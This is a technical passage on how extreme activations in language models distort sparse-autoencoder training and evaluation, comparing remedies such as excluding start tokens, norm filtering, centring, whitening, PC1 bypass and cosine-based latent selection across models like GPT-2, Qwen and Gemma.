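Comparing types of dictionary gave a more consistent result. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, 95% to 100% of the top 50 latents had a match in each of the eight models tested. TopK, BatchTopK and a version of JumpReLU showed the reversal, with important latents less reproducible than the rest, in the six models where PC1 held at least 93% of the variance. The L1 dictionaries had different numbers of active latents, so this comparison can't isolate the penalty's effect, but together with the GPT-2 experiment it is strong evidence that the penalty matters.

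Initialising one of GPT-2's latents along PC1 reduced the typical number of tiles from 65 to one and raised the matching rate of the top 50 from 5.5% to 68%. It also made the dictionary less accurate, with content FVU rising from 14.9% to 16.5%. Doubling the number of latents had almost no effect on the number of tiles, but halving the limit on active latents from 64 to 32 roughly halved the number of tiles, to 35.

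### What the reconstruction score hides

Massive activations also inflate the usual measure of accuracy. As shown earlier, if a dictionary reconstructs PC1 almost perfectly, content FVU is about 1/(1 − w₁) times the reported FVU, where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance. The dictionaries that Delisle and Tan trained meet this condition well, since errors along PC1 made up less than 0.3% of their total error. The formula matched the measured ratio to within 0.2% in all nine models.

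In Qwen-2.5-7B, the dictionary explains 99.96% of the total variance but fails to explain 33% of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1). The usual score, total explained variance, therefore understates the error outside PC1 by a factor of about 890. In Gemma-2-9B, the factor is 3.3.

Ranking models by the usual score can therefore reverse their order. In the table's FVU column, Qwen's dictionary is the most accurate of the nine and Gemma-2-9B's is the least. Outside PC1, Qwen's is the least accurate, and Pythia-70M's, which is third from last by the usual score, is the most accurate.

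The score mostly reflects the length of the activation vector. In Pythia-1.4B, the PC1 value and the activation's length had a correlation above 0.999. PC1 alone was a poor predictor of most other things the researchers tested, such as how uncertain the model was about the next token. A dictionary that reconstructs PC1 well has learned little beyond which tokens have extreme activations.

Reconstructing PC1 also uses up latents. On high-norm tokens in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1, which leaves almost none for anything else. On ordinary tokens, the count was about 3 in GPT-2 and 1 in Pythia-1.4B, but 27 in Qwen. A likely reason is that mean subtraction leaves an offset on Qwen's ordinary tokens. If so, a large share of the latents active on those tokens are correcting for the effect of a few extreme tokens.

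The error outside PC1 is also uneven across tokens. In Qwen, a high-norm token had about 18 times as much of this squared error as an ordinary one. High-norm tokens were 1.9% of the sample, so they accounted for about a quarter of this error. In GPT-2, they had less error than ordinary tokens.

These figures come from dictionaries trained on mean-centred activations, including those from the extreme tokens. Several published suites rescale activations or leave out some tokens, which considerably narrows the gap between the two scores.

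### Latents that are dead before training starts

Dimension-level outliers cause a different problem, dead latents. Simon and colleagues trained TopK dictionaries with identical settings on models of text, images, proteins and DNA. Almost no latents were dead in GPT-2, but 72% were dead in AlphaFold3, which predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules. Within ESM3, a protein language model, the rate ranged from over 80% in early layers to under 20% in later ones. Because the settings were identical, these differences had to come from the activations of the individual layers.

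A dictionary's encoder weights are random before training, so a coordinate with extreme values can determine which latents respond. Suppose one coordinate is always about 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If a latent's weight on that coordinate is 0.01, the coordinate adds 10 to the latent's score on every token, and if the weight is −0.01, it subtracts 10. The other coordinates rarely change the score by more than a few units, so the first latent responds to nearly every token and the second to almost none.

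In general, a latent with encoder weights w gives an activation x the score

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

where μ is the mean activation. The first term is a fixed shift, and the second is a signal that depends on the token. Simon and colleagues compare their sizes with the ratio

γ = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where σ lists the standard deviation of each coordinate. For random weights of length 1 in d dimensions, the shift varies between latents with a standard deviation of ‖μ‖/√d, and the signal varies between tokens with a standard deviation of about ‖σ‖/√d. The √d cancels, so the prediction depends only on γ and applies to models of any width.

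A latent is dead at the start if its shift is so negative that no token's signal can bring the score above zero. With 100,000 tokens and a normally distributed signal, the largest value should be about 4.26 standard deviations. Call this number C. The share of latents that ReLU silences on every token is then

Φ(−C/γ)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. This gives about one latent in 100,000 when γ = 1, 20% when γ = 5 and 39% when γ = 15. The share can't exceed 50%, because a random latent is equally likely to have a positive or a negative shift.

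TopK is stricter, since a latent must also rank among the k highest scores on at least one token. When γ is large, the shifts decide the ranking and the same k latents win almost every time. The share of dead latents, including those that ReLU already silences, becomes approximately

Φ(t − C/γ), with t = Φ⁻¹(1 − k/n)

for a dictionary of n latents. With 8,192 latents and k = 64, t is 2.42. The formula gives 94% dead at γ = 5 and 98% at γ = 15. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and about 98% of its dictionary's latents were in fact dead at initialisation.

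The researchers tested the prediction on artificial data, where they could set γ, and the death rate rose steadily with γ. They then computed γ for 454 combinations of model and layer. The rank correlation between γ and the share of dead latents at initialisation was 0.82 for latents that ReLU keeps at zero and 0.89 for latents that TopK never selects. A correlation of 1 would mean that γ and the share of dead latents ranked the combinations in the same order.

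The formula fails in some layers. If a few tokens have much stronger signals than a normal distribution would produce, they can activate latents that the formula counts as dead. If nearly all the variance lies in a few directions, latents can instead die even without an offset. In the DNA model Evo1, four directions hold 99% of the variance, and 73% of latents were dead at initialisation after the researchers had removed the offset.

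High-norm outliers can also hide a large offset, because they inflate σ more than μ and so make the ratio γ look smaller. Rescaling each activation to the same length before measuring γ raised it by a median factor of 2.5 in GPT-2 and 4.3 in ModernBERT-Large.

The offset that the dictionary subtracts from its input affects how soon latents silenced by ReLU revive. In the artificial data, this offset reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps when γ was 5 or less. When γ was 30 or more, it reached only 50% to 70% after two million steps, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead. With the offset frozen, latents with permanently negative scores never recovered.

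The offset learns slowly because the gradient for an encoder weight grows with the size of the input, while the gradient for the offset doesn't. The latents that are already active therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes most of the error that would have pushed the offset towards the mean. Gao and colleagues' auxiliary loss doesn't speed up the offset's learning, since it also applies ReLU and so gives no gradient to latents with negative scores. It does prevent some further deaths when γ is moderate.

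### The evidence from language models

Most of the evidence for this theory comes from models other than language models. Language models account for 87 of the 454 combinations, which cover GPT-2, two small Pythia models and two versions of ModernBERT. Simon and colleagues report that they could train dictionaries with no dead latents for all their language models, but they trained these dictionaries on only three of the five, at one middle layer each, with 8,192 latents.

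Dictionaries for language models can also have many dead latents at initialisation. The share was 55% at one layer of ModernBERT and 35% at one layer of ModernBERT-Large. But the ModernBERT-Large dictionary was trained on a different layer, so it is unclear how many of those latents would have recovered.

None of the five is a large GPT-style model such as Llama, Gemma or Qwen. The results also don't explain why so many of the latents were dead in the dictionaries of Templeton and colleagues, the largest of which had 34 million. An offset could have contributed, but so could the rarity of the features that such large dictionaries have to find.

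Delisle and Tan counted 2,962 of 3,072 latents as alive in their GPT-2 dictionary, but only 5,098 of 14,336 in their dictionary for the larger Qwen-2.5-7B. The Qwen count rose to 7,638 when they removed the first principal component (PC1) before training. They had already subtracted the mean in both cases, so an ordinary constant offset can't be the cause, but an offset that high-norm tokens leave after the subtraction might be. Their cutoff appears to require a latent to activate on about one token in a thousand, so many of the missing latents may just be rare.

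## Leaving out start tokens and other special tokens

Many extreme activations occur on the first token of a window, so the simplest remedy is to leave that token out of the training sample. Some researchers drop whatever token is at position zero. Others drop particular tokens wherever they occur, usually the BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. They sometimes also drop chat-template tokens, which show an instruction-tuned model where each message starts and who wrote it.

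Excluding position zero and excluding special tokens remove the same activation from a text that opens with a BOS token and contains no other special tokens. On other text they can remove entirely different ones. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024), which trains one dictionary on all of a model's layers, joins 1,024 texts with an end-of-sequence token between them, cuts the result into windows of 2,048 tokens, and discards the activations at special tokens. Most windows start in the middle of a text, so this method keeps the ordinary word at position zero and discards the separators further along. Excluding position zero would instead discard that word and keep the separators.

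A few recipes use neither rule. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* counts every position in its 128-token windows toward its sample of 210,000 activations, including about 1,640 first positions and any padding.

### How much each rule removes

Delisle and Tan tested the effect of excluding tokens on 128 Wikipedia texts, each cut off at 128 tokens. They computed PC1 and its share of the variance on all tokens, then without position zero, and then without position zero or any special tokens. They also ran Llama and Gemma with the automatic BOS token switched off.

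| Model | PC1's share, all tokens | Without position zero | Without special tokens either |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.7% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.6% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no BOS added | 98.2% | 91.3% | 91.3% |
| Pythia-160M | 92.4% | 88.2% | 88.2% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 95.7% | 91.6% | 91.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 76.5% | 66.7% | 14.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B, no BOS added | 8.8% | 8.7% | 8.7% |

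In GPT-2, and in Llama with its usual BOS token, dropping one position per text removes the dominant direction almost completely. In the Pythia models and Qwen, PC1's share of the variance stays close to 100%, so the effect is easier to see in the ratio of PC1's variance to that of all other directions together. Dropping position zero lowers this ratio from about 770 to about 310 in Qwen, and from 22 to 11 in Pythia-1.4B.

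The results barely changed when Delisle and Tan raised the limit to 512 tokens. This is weak evidence about long windows, because the texts averaged only 100 to 110 tokens even with the higher limit.

Gemma is the odd case. Its outliers are on the BOS token, but dropping position zero lowers PC1's share by only ten percentage points, probably because of padding. Sequences in a batch need equal length, and if the padding goes in front of a short text, its BOS token is no longer at position zero. The token counts fit this explanation. Adding a BOS token to each of the 128 texts increased the total by only 78, so the other 50 texts must already have filled the window and lost a token. Only those 50 would have had their BOS token at position zero. If PC1's variance comes from the BOS tokens, removing 50 of the 128 should lower its share from 76.5% to about 66.5%, and the measured value is 66.7%.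 At the 512-token limit, every text was short enough to need padding, and dropping position zero changed nothing.

Anyone who writes "drop position zero" in a data pipeline can make this mistake without noticing. For a model that adds a BOS token, excluding that token by its ID is safer than excluding it by position.

### Why one rule cannot serve every model

The two Llama rows come from the same model and texts. With a BOS token, nearly all the extreme activations are at position zero, but without one, many appear at later positions, on tokens that neither rule excludes. The BOS token should therefore stay in the model's input even if its activation is left out of the sample, which is what Lieberum and colleagues and He and colleagues do.

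This affects the choice between truncating and chunking documents. If someone splits long documents into windows for Llama and puts a BOS token only at the start of each document, every window after the first resembles the row without BOS, where PC1 still holds 91% of the variance after the same tokens are excluded. Putting a BOS token at the start of every window avoids this, but the model then processes text from the middle of a document as if it were the beginning.

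However, adding a BOS token doesn't move the outliers to it in every model. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (2024) compared runs with and without one. In LLaMA2-7B and LLaMA2-13B, the extreme values stayed at the same positions and in the same coordinates, while in Mixtral-8x7B some of them moved to the BOS token. So a rule for leaving out tokens that works for Llama 3.1 may fail for LLaMA2.

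Released dictionaries can be used to estimate how much variance the dominant direction (PC1) explains after special tokens are excluded. Delisle and Tan evaluated dictionaries for Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 from suites that exclude start, end and padding tokens, which confirms that the Gemma 3 suite kept the Gemma 2 exclusions. They reported the ratio of content FVU to ordinary FVU. This ratio is about 1/(1 − w₁), where w₁ is PC1's share of the variance on the remaining tokens, so w₁ can be estimated from it.

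In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the ratio is 1.02, which implies that PC1 holds only about 2% of the remaining variance. The middle-layer ratio is 1.56 for Gemma-2-9B (about 36%) and about 2.2 for Gemma-3-1B (about 54%). So a standard list of exclusions works almost perfectly on Llama, but in Gemma 3 more than half of the remaining variance still lies along one direction. Some of that variance may reflect real content, since ordinary tokens need not vary equally in all directions.

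Research on image models suggests that outliers at unpredictable positions can also be handled by giving the model a dedicated token for them. DINOv2, which turns an image into a grid of patches, produces very long activations on some of the patches. Delisle and Tan used an earlier technique that moves the output of 50 neurons into an extra token that corresponds to no part of the image. The first principal component's share of the patch variance fell from 96% to 4%, and the longest patch activation fell from 57 times the median length to 2.3 times. They then left the extra token, which held the outliers, out of the sample. But the method changes the model's computation, so the dictionary describes a slightly different model from the one people use.

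### Running a dictionary on excluded tokens

A dictionary isn't trained to reconstruct activations from tokens left out of its training sample. It still produces an output for them, because the encoder and decoder accept any vector, but the output can be far from the true activation.

Suppose a latent's encoder direction has length 1. An ordinary activation of length 1 with a cosine of 0.8 to this direction gets a score of 0.8. A start token activation of length 50 that is almost perpendicular to it, with a cosine of 0.05, gets 2.5. The start token therefore activates the latent about three times as strongly as text that matches the latent. If someone includes start tokens when collecting each latent's strongest examples, many latents may appear to respond to the start of a text. A JumpReLU dictionary doesn't limit the number of active latents per token, so a single start token might activate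 hundreds of them.

The errors matter most when researchers splice a dictionary into the language model, replacing the original activations with the reconstructions and letting the remaining layers run. The increase in the model's prediction loss measures what the dictionary has lost. The safe way to splice is to use the reconstruction only where the dictionary has relevant training:

x′ = x̂ at kept tokens, and x′ = x at excluded tokens

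Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries without the longest activations, using a length cutoff instead of a list of tokens, and then applied them to every token, including the ones left out. In GPT-2, where the outliers are mostly first tokens, the loss with the dictionary spliced in was 5.32, compared with 4.11 for a dictionary trained on everything. The FVU was 3.5, which is much worse than always guessing the mean. The error came from the small group of tokens left out of training. On tokens below the cutoff, the dictionary was about as accurate as the other one, with a content FVU of 13.4% compared with 13.6%.

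The same mistake raised the loss from 3.04 to 3.77 in Gemma-2-2B, from 2.50 to 2.87 in Qwen-2.5-7B and from 3.20 to 3.50 in Pythia-1.4B. Users of downloaded dictionaries face the same risk. Delisle and Tan tested one of the Qwen suite's dictionaries for an early layer of Qwen3-8B and measured an FVU of 1.02 over all tokens, but 0.24 after leaving out the 0.8% of tokens with the largest activation norms.

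Passing tokens through unchanged makes scores harder to compare, because those tokens have no error. Leaving them out of the evaluation can raise the ordinary FVU, since it removes variance that the dictionary explained easily. Delisle and Tan scored a released Pythia-160M dictionary with and without the first position of each 128-token window. Leaving it out raised the FVU from 2.4% to 4.0%, although the dictionary was the same. Content FVU rose only from 19.4% to 20.3%. A comparison between two suites is fair only if it uses the same tokens for both.

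### Position zero in circuit tracing

Circuit tracing uses dictionaries to work out which latents led a model to a particular prediction. It usually uses transcoders, which are dictionaries that predict an MLP's output from its input. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes an open-source library that builds a graph of the direct effects among input tokens, active latents and likely next tokens. The graph also contains error nodes, which represent the difference between each MLP's true output and the transcoder's prediction.

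Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes two ways of using transcoders. A local replacement model adds the reconstruction error back through error nodes, so every MLP output stays exactly as it was. This gives a spliced dictionary the pass-through it needs, and a poor prediction at the BOS token only makes an error node larger. A full replacement model uses only the transcoders' predictions, so a poor prediction at the BOS token feeds into every later layer, and later tokens attend heavily to that position.

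The library supports the Gemma 2 transcoders from Lieberum and colleagues, which were trained without BOS activations. In one experiment, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a Spanish prompt about Michael Jordan's sport and set the latents for Spanish to −2 times their normal value at every position except the BOS token. The model continued in English. Skipping BOS makes sense for these transcoders, because their latents' values there mean little and a change could disturb the attention sink for the whole text.

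A large error node matters less at the BOS token than elsewhere. The BOS activation is the same for every prompt, so it can't explain why one prompt leads to "Austin" and another to "Sacramento". The method also treats attention weights as fixed, so the graph leaves out the BOS token's main effect as an attention sink, which is to draw attention away from other tokens. But if the model runs without a BOS token, position zero holds the prompt's first word, and dropping that position can hide a latent that matters, especially in a short prompt.

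### Keeping the start token but spending less on it

A milder alternative to excluding start tokens is to let the number of active latents vary between tokens. A TopK dictionary with k = 32 uses 32 latents on a start token even when one would be enough, while BatchTopK can use fewer. Bussmann and colleagues counted active latents per token in GPT-2 small and found a small group of tokens with very few. Their windows were 128 tokens long and the group made up almost exactly one token in 128, so they concluded that these were probably the BOS tokens.

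The saving is small. If the start token used one latent instead of 32, the other 127 tokens would average 32.24 latents each instead of 32. The saving is even smaller with longer windows.

The flexible limit also does little to prevent the unstable latents that extreme activations produce, which appeared in both BatchTopK and TopK dictionaries. In Llama, Delisle and Tan found that the 62 latents sharing PC1 activated almost only at the BOS token, and 3% of them had a match in another run. Leaving BOS activations out of the sample removes the reason these latents form, so it is the more thorough solution for Llama.

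### Are chat-template tokens noise?

Lists of excluded tokens mostly come from work on dictionaries trained on web text, which has no chat markers. Instruction-tuned models process chat markers in every conversation. Some software labels turn markers as special, so a researcher who filters out special tokens by that label may unintentionally remove all of them. In Qwen's chat models, the marker that ends a turn is also the end-of-sequence token, so even the standard exclusion of BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens removes one marker from every message.

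One reason to drop special tokens is that those inside a window can be outliers too. The best evidence in the work discussed here comes from the separators between documents. Delisle and Tan evaluated the Pythia-160M dictionary on 2,049-token windows that joined several texts, with and without the end-of-sequence tokens between them. Only 22 of the 100,000 tokens (0.02%) were separators, but leaving them out lowered PC1's share of the variance from 33.0% to 31.6%. This implies that they held about 2% of all the variance, so each contributed roughly a hundred times as much as an average token. If turn markers behave in the same way, a long conversation with hundreds of them could distort a dictionary as much as start tokens do. Markers are also highly repetitive, so a few latents that respond only to the marker would explain much of their activation.

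Unlike a BOS token, a turn marker follows other text, so its activation can depend on everything before it. The last marker before a reply has to carry information about the conversation, since the model predicts the first word of the reply from that position. For example, if the model is about to refuse a request, the information that makes "Sorry" the likely first word must be in that marker's activation by the last layer.

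The Spanish example from Hanna and colleagues shows that tokens with little meaning of their own can hold information about the next word. The prompt ends in "al", roughly "at the", and the latents they group under "sports" are all active on that word because the model is using that position to prepare for "baloncesto" (basketball). A marker that ends the user's turn and opens the assistant's also comes just before text the model has to produce, but one prompt in a base model is only indirect evidence about chat markers.

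Dropping the markers from the sample would leave some information about roles and turns. The model still processes the markers, and later tokens can pick up the information through attention, so latents for "this is the assistant speaking" might form from the words of the reply. But the dictionary would miss anything the model represents only at the markers, such as a decision about how to answer, made before the answer begins. People who want to monitor an AI system are likely to care about those activations.

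The Gemma 3 chat dictionaries would be a good place to settle the question, because McDougall and colleagues trained them on conversations in the model's own format. They report excluding start, end and padding tokens, which, read literally, leaves the turn markers in. A direct test would train two dictionaries on the same conversations, one with the markers and one without, and check whether the first has latents active at the markers that predict the reply and recur across random seeds. In the meantime, measuring the norms of the marker activations takes little compute. If the norms are ordinary, the markers can stay in the sample without dominating the loss. If they are extreme, dropping the markers by token identity also discards any content they carry, and reducing their weight in the loss may be better.

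## Filtering, rescaling, centring or removing a direction

Leaving out start tokens works for Llama 3.1, but not for Qwen-2.5-7B or the Pythia models, where extreme activations also occur at other positions. Other remedies act directly on the activation vectors, whichever tokens they come from. In the table, μ is the mean activation, v₁ is the direction of the first principal component (PC1), and c and s are numbers the researcher chooses.

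| Remedy | Training input | Needed to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Norm filter | x, if ‖x − μ‖ ≤ c × the median of ‖x − μ‖ | The original vectors of the removed tokens |
| Fixed scalar | x / s | s |
| Unit norm | (x − μ) / ‖x − μ‖ | μ and each token's length |
| Mean subtraction | x − μ | μ |
| Whitening | x − μ, divided along each principal direction i by √(λᵢ + ε) | μ, the directions and their variances λᵢ |
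| PC1 bypass | (x − μ) − [v₁·(x − μ)]v₁ | μ, v₁ and each token's PC1 value |

In the earlier example of a 128-token window, one vector of length 50 accounts for 95% of the total squared length. Multiplying every vector by a fixed scalar leaves that share unchanged, and subtracting the mean lowers it only to about 94%. Rescaling each vector to unit norm lowers it to 1/128, or 0.8%. Filtering out vectors longer than ten times the median length removes the vector completely, while bypass removes only the part along v₁.

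### Dropping long vectors

The Qwen Team filtered out extremely long vectors without giving a cutoff, so Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length on Qwen3-8B activations. In an early layer and a middle layer, all three cutoffs removed the same 0.8% of tokens, so almost no vectors had lengths between 5 and 20 times the median. Removing these tokens reduced the first principal component's share of the variance from over 99% to under 3%.

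The windows were 128 tokens long, so one token is 0.78% of a window. The filter therefore removed about one token per window, presumably the first in most cases, since *Qwen-Scope* reports that outliers occur especially there. In windows of 1,024 tokens, the same filter would remove about 0.1% of tokens.

The cutoff mattered more in a late layer. Cutoffs of 5 and 10 still removed 0.8% of tokens there, but a cutoff of 20 removed none, and PC1 still accounted for 75% of the variance. A cutoff that works in one layer can therefore remove no tokens in another.

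The Qwen Team's released dictionaries reconstruct the long vectors in the early and middle layers very badly, as one would expect if the filter had removed them from training. In the late layer, the dictionaries reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly with the long vectors included, so the filter probably did not remove those vectors. If the cutoff was a multiple of the median, that multiple was probably above ten.

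To measure how filtering affects the remaining tokens, Delisle and Tan trained TopK dictionaries after removing vectors longer than ten times the median length. They compared these with a standard dictionary, for which they only subtracted the mean, and with whitening and bypass. The table gives content FVU on tokens below the cutoff, averaged over three seeds. The bypass dictionaries used 63 active latents plus the PC1 value, to match the 64 active latents of the others.

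| Model | Standard | Norm filter | Whitening | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 13.6% | 13.4% | 13.4% | 13.4% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 22.9% | 22.8% | 22.7% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 19.8% | 19.5% | 20.0% | 19.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 27.8% | 34.3% | 22.8% | 23.6% |

In three models, filtering reduced the error on ordinary tokens by at most 0.3 percentage points. In Qwen it raised the error from 27.8% to 34.3%, and the reason is unclear. Part of the cause may be that a few extreme tokens shift the mean, so subtracting it adds the same offset to all the other tokens. On Qwen's ordinary tokens, about 95% of the squared distance from the mean lies along PC1, which matches the earlier estimate of an offset four times as long as the rest of the vector. Filtering after subtracting the mean doesn't remove this offset, but calculating a new mean from the remaining tokens would. However, the offset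 is also present in the standard dictionary's training data, so it can't be the whole explanation.

### Rescaling

Multiplying activations by a fixed scalar lets researchers reuse training settings across layers. It does nothing about outliers, because it doesn't change the first principal component's share of the variance, the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) or the ratio between the lengths of long and ordinary vectors.

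Scaling each vector to unit norm does change that ratio. Delisle and Tan tested this and a variant that also subtracts the mean of each vector's own entries, as Gao and colleagues do. Delisle and Tan saved the vectors' lengths and restored them before scoring.

Neither version improved reconstruction in GPT-2 or Pythia-1.4B. In Qwen, where they report only the variant, content FVU over all tokens rose from 32.3% to 47.4%. A likely reason is that reconstruction is scored in the original units, so errors on long vectors still count at full size. A 10% error on a vector of length 50 has length 5, and training on unit vectors gives that error no extra weight. The offset may also contribute, since a Qwen token that lies mostly along PC1 after centring still does so after scaling.

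Rescaling also changes what a published score means. For one of OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, content FVU is 1.03 times ordinary FVU on normalised activations, but 10.9 times ordinary FVU on the original activations. Ordinary FVU understates content FVU less on normalised activations, but this normalised score isn't directly comparable with the FVU of a dictionary trained on unscaled activations.

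### Centring

Subtracting the mean removes the constant offset in the activations that leaves latents dead before training starts. Simon and colleagues start the dictionary's offset b at the centre of the activations instead of at zero. At the start of training, this is equivalent to subtracting the mean, because the dictionary subtracts b from its input and adds it back to its output.

Without any auxiliary loss, centring reduced the share of dead latents at initialisation from 83% to nearly zero in the protein model ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% in AlphaFold3. By the end of training on a middle layer of ESM3, about 75% of latents were dead without centring and about 25% with the auxiliary loss of Gao and colleagues, while the share stayed close to zero with centring.

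The extra live latents were also useful. The researchers counted a known biological concept as captured if at least one latent identified it with an F1 score above 0.7 (the maximum is 1). Of 187 concepts, the centred dictionary with 2,048 latents captured 100 and the uncentred one 61. An uncentred dictionary four times as large captured only 73. On artificial data with a severe offset, the average cosine similarity between the true directions and their closest learned ones was 0.97 with centring and 0.38 without.

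Scaling each token cut the share of dead latents in ESM3 to about 20%, but the dictionary captured fewer concepts than the uncentred baseline.

For GPT-2 and the Pythia models, centring changed little, because their offsets are small compared with the variation between tokens. Centring also doesn't remove high-norm outliers, as Delisle and Tan found with their mean-centred dictionaries.

The choice of centre can matter when a few vectors are very long. Simon and colleagues recommend the geometric median, which they found worked better than the arithmetic mean in some models. The median looks promising for Qwen-2.5-7B, since a centre close to its ordinary tokens would remove most of their offset. Delisle and Tan used the arithmetic mean, so their Qwen results don't show whether the median would help.

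### Whitening

Whitening makes the activations vary by similar amounts in every direction. The earlier activations (10, 1), (10, −1), (−10, 1) and (−10, −1) have variances of 100 and 1 along the two coordinates. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation gives (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1). A dictionary that fails to reconstruct the second coordinate then misses half the variance instead of about 1%.

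The small constant ε keeps whitening from greatly magnifying directions that hardly vary. Delisle and Tan set it to one ten-thousandth of PC1's variance. In Qwen, that is about 300 times the average variance of the other directions, so most of them are divided by nearly the same number. Whitening mainly shrinks PC1 from 99.9% of the variance to roughly a tenth. It therefore has almost the same effect as bypass in this model, which would explain why their content errors are so similar.

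Whitening worsens the reconstruction of PC1 itself. In Qwen, it lowered content FVU over all tokens by 39% but raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard dictionary.

Whitening also helps when centring leaves many latents dead. In the DNA model Evo1, whose variance lies in very few directions, whitening reduced the share of dead latents to zero. Simon and colleagues suggest measuring the effective rank, roughly the number of directions the variance is spread across. They found that centring left many latents dead when the effective rank was below about 2% of the activation's dimensions.

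### Removing PC1 and adding it back

Bypass takes PC1 out of the dictionary's input but leaves it in the language model. Delisle and Tan estimate v₁ from 50,000 activations, subtract each token's component along it, and train the dictionary on what remains. When they splice the dictionary into the model, they add the component back exactly:

x̂ = μ + b + Dz + [v₁·(x − μ)]v₁

No latent has to reconstruct PC1, so runs no longer differ in which set of latents they use to reconstruct it. In the six models with the strongest PC1, the share of the 50 most important latents that had a match in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. In the two Gemma models, it rose from 87% and 92% to 93.5% and 94.5%.

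Bypass also improved reconstruction. Over all tokens, content FVU fell by 34% in Qwen and by 0.8% to 4.9% in the other eight models. Some of this gain came from the PC1 value, which acts as a 65th coefficient. With one fewer active latent, bypass kept 99% of the gain in Qwen and 68% to 80% in the three other models tested. In Qwen, two thirds of the improvement came from high-norm tokens, where the standard dictionary had used nearly all its active latents on PC1. In GPT-2, 84% of the improvement came from ordinary tokens.

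The next table gives the language model's prediction loss, in nats, with each dictionary spliced in at every token. The rescaling column is for the variant that also subtracts the mean of each vector's entries.

| Model | Standard | Norm filter | Rescaling | Whitening | PC1 bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 4.11 | 5.32 | 4.13 | 4.14 | 4.12 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 3.20 | 3.50 | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.18 |
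| Gemma-2-2B | 3.04 | 3.77 | 3.04 | 3.04 | 3.04 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.50 | 2.87 | 2.66 | 2.46 | 2.47 |

The filter is the only remedy that does serious damage in every model. Passing the long vectors through unchanged, as described earlier, would avoid this damage. The other remedies differ from one another by more than a few hundredths only in Qwen.

Bypass has no advantage where PC1 is weak. In the last layer of Pythia-1.4B, it lowered the match rate of the top 50 latents from 96% to 92%. Removing more than one component didn't consistently help. In Pythia-160M, removing one component raised the match rate from 4% to 86%, and removing 2 to 50 components gave rates from 74% to 90%.

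Evidence is mixed on whether bypass makes latents more useful. With bypass, the score for predicting activations from written descriptions rose from 0.47 to 0.73 for GPT-2's 100 most important latents, but fell from 0.84 to 0.74 for Llama-3.1-8B. Delisle and Tan also trained classifiers for sentiment, news topic and emotion on 20 latents at a time. On average over these tasks, bypass changed accuracy by less than one percentage point in every model.

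Someone who only needs a reliable ranking of latents can keep an existing dictionary and exclude those partly aligned with PC1. Delisle and Tan excluded latents whose squared cosine with PC1 was at least 0.01, which made up 0.7% to 3.9% of the live latents. Of the 50 most important remaining latents, 77.5% to 96% had a match in another run, about as many as with bypass.

In a GPT-2 experiment with ten seeds, the top-50 match rate was 5.5% for standard dictionaries, 40% for dictionaries trained without the first position and 65% for bypass. This comparison may understate the value of dropping the first position, because the researchers measured importance at every position, including the one excluded from training. Measuring it only at later positions raised the standard dictionaries' rate to 70% without retraining.

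### Choosing latents by direction instead of length

Another remedy changes how the dictionary chooses its latents. Ordinarily, a latent with encoder weights w gives an activation x the score

w·x = ‖w‖ × ‖x‖ × cos θ

where θ is the angle between them. The score therefore grows with the length of the activation as well as with how closely it matches the latent's direction.

Activation length matters most for BatchTopK, where tokens compete for a shared number of active latents. Suppose a short activation of length 1 has cosines of 0.8 and 0.3 with two latents, and a long one of length 10 has cosines of 0.5 and 0.2. If the encoder weights have length 1, the scores are 0.8 and 0.3 for the short activation and 5 and 2 for the long one. With two places available, both go to the long activation, even though the short one has the highest cosine. Ranking by cosine would give each activation one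 place.

*Size Doesn't Matter* (ICML 2026) replaces the usual score with a learned blend of cosine similarity and activation length. In one version, each latent learns how much length should count. Training could have restored the usual score, but the paper reports that no latent gave length more than half its usual influence.

The main comparison used a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, 50 million tokens and 65,536 latents, with 80 active on average. It measured how accurately the single best latent could classify texts by a known property. Cosine scoring improved accuracy by 11.8 percentage points for BatchTopK, 5 to 7 for TopK and 12 to 14 for AbsTopK, which ranks latents by the absolute size of their scores.

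Activation length shouldn't affect which latents are selected when each token has its own limit, because it multiplies all of a token's scores by the same number. The paper therefore predicted a smaller advantage for the two per-token methods. The TopK result fits this prediction, but the AbsTopK result doesn't. The paper attributes the remaining advantage to the length of the encoder weights, which is the other length in the formula. Some latents develop long weight vectors and are selected on most tokens, which keeps other latents from being selected. About 92% of latents were dead in each of the two ordinary per-token dictionaries, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them.

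That death rate makes the ordinary dictionaries a weak baseline. The Qwen Team also trained TopK dictionaries on Qwen3-8B, with the same number of latents and either 50 or 100 active, and *Qwen-Scope* reports negligible dead latents in almost all its releases. Those dictionaries had an auxiliary loss too, as well as the norm filter. Ordinary scoring therefore doesn't inevitably produce so many dead latents, and the per-token gains from cosine scoring might shrink against a better-trained baseline.

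The BatchTopK result is more relevant to outliers. Reweighting each token's loss to equalise the gradients barely closed the gap, which suggests that the choice of latents matters more than the size of the errors. But Qwen3-8B is one of the two models in which the Qwen Team found outliers most often, and the paper reports that the advantage doesn't hold for every task or layer. The paper's abstract still recommends cosine scoring as the default for models that normalise activations before each module.

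### What a filter might discard

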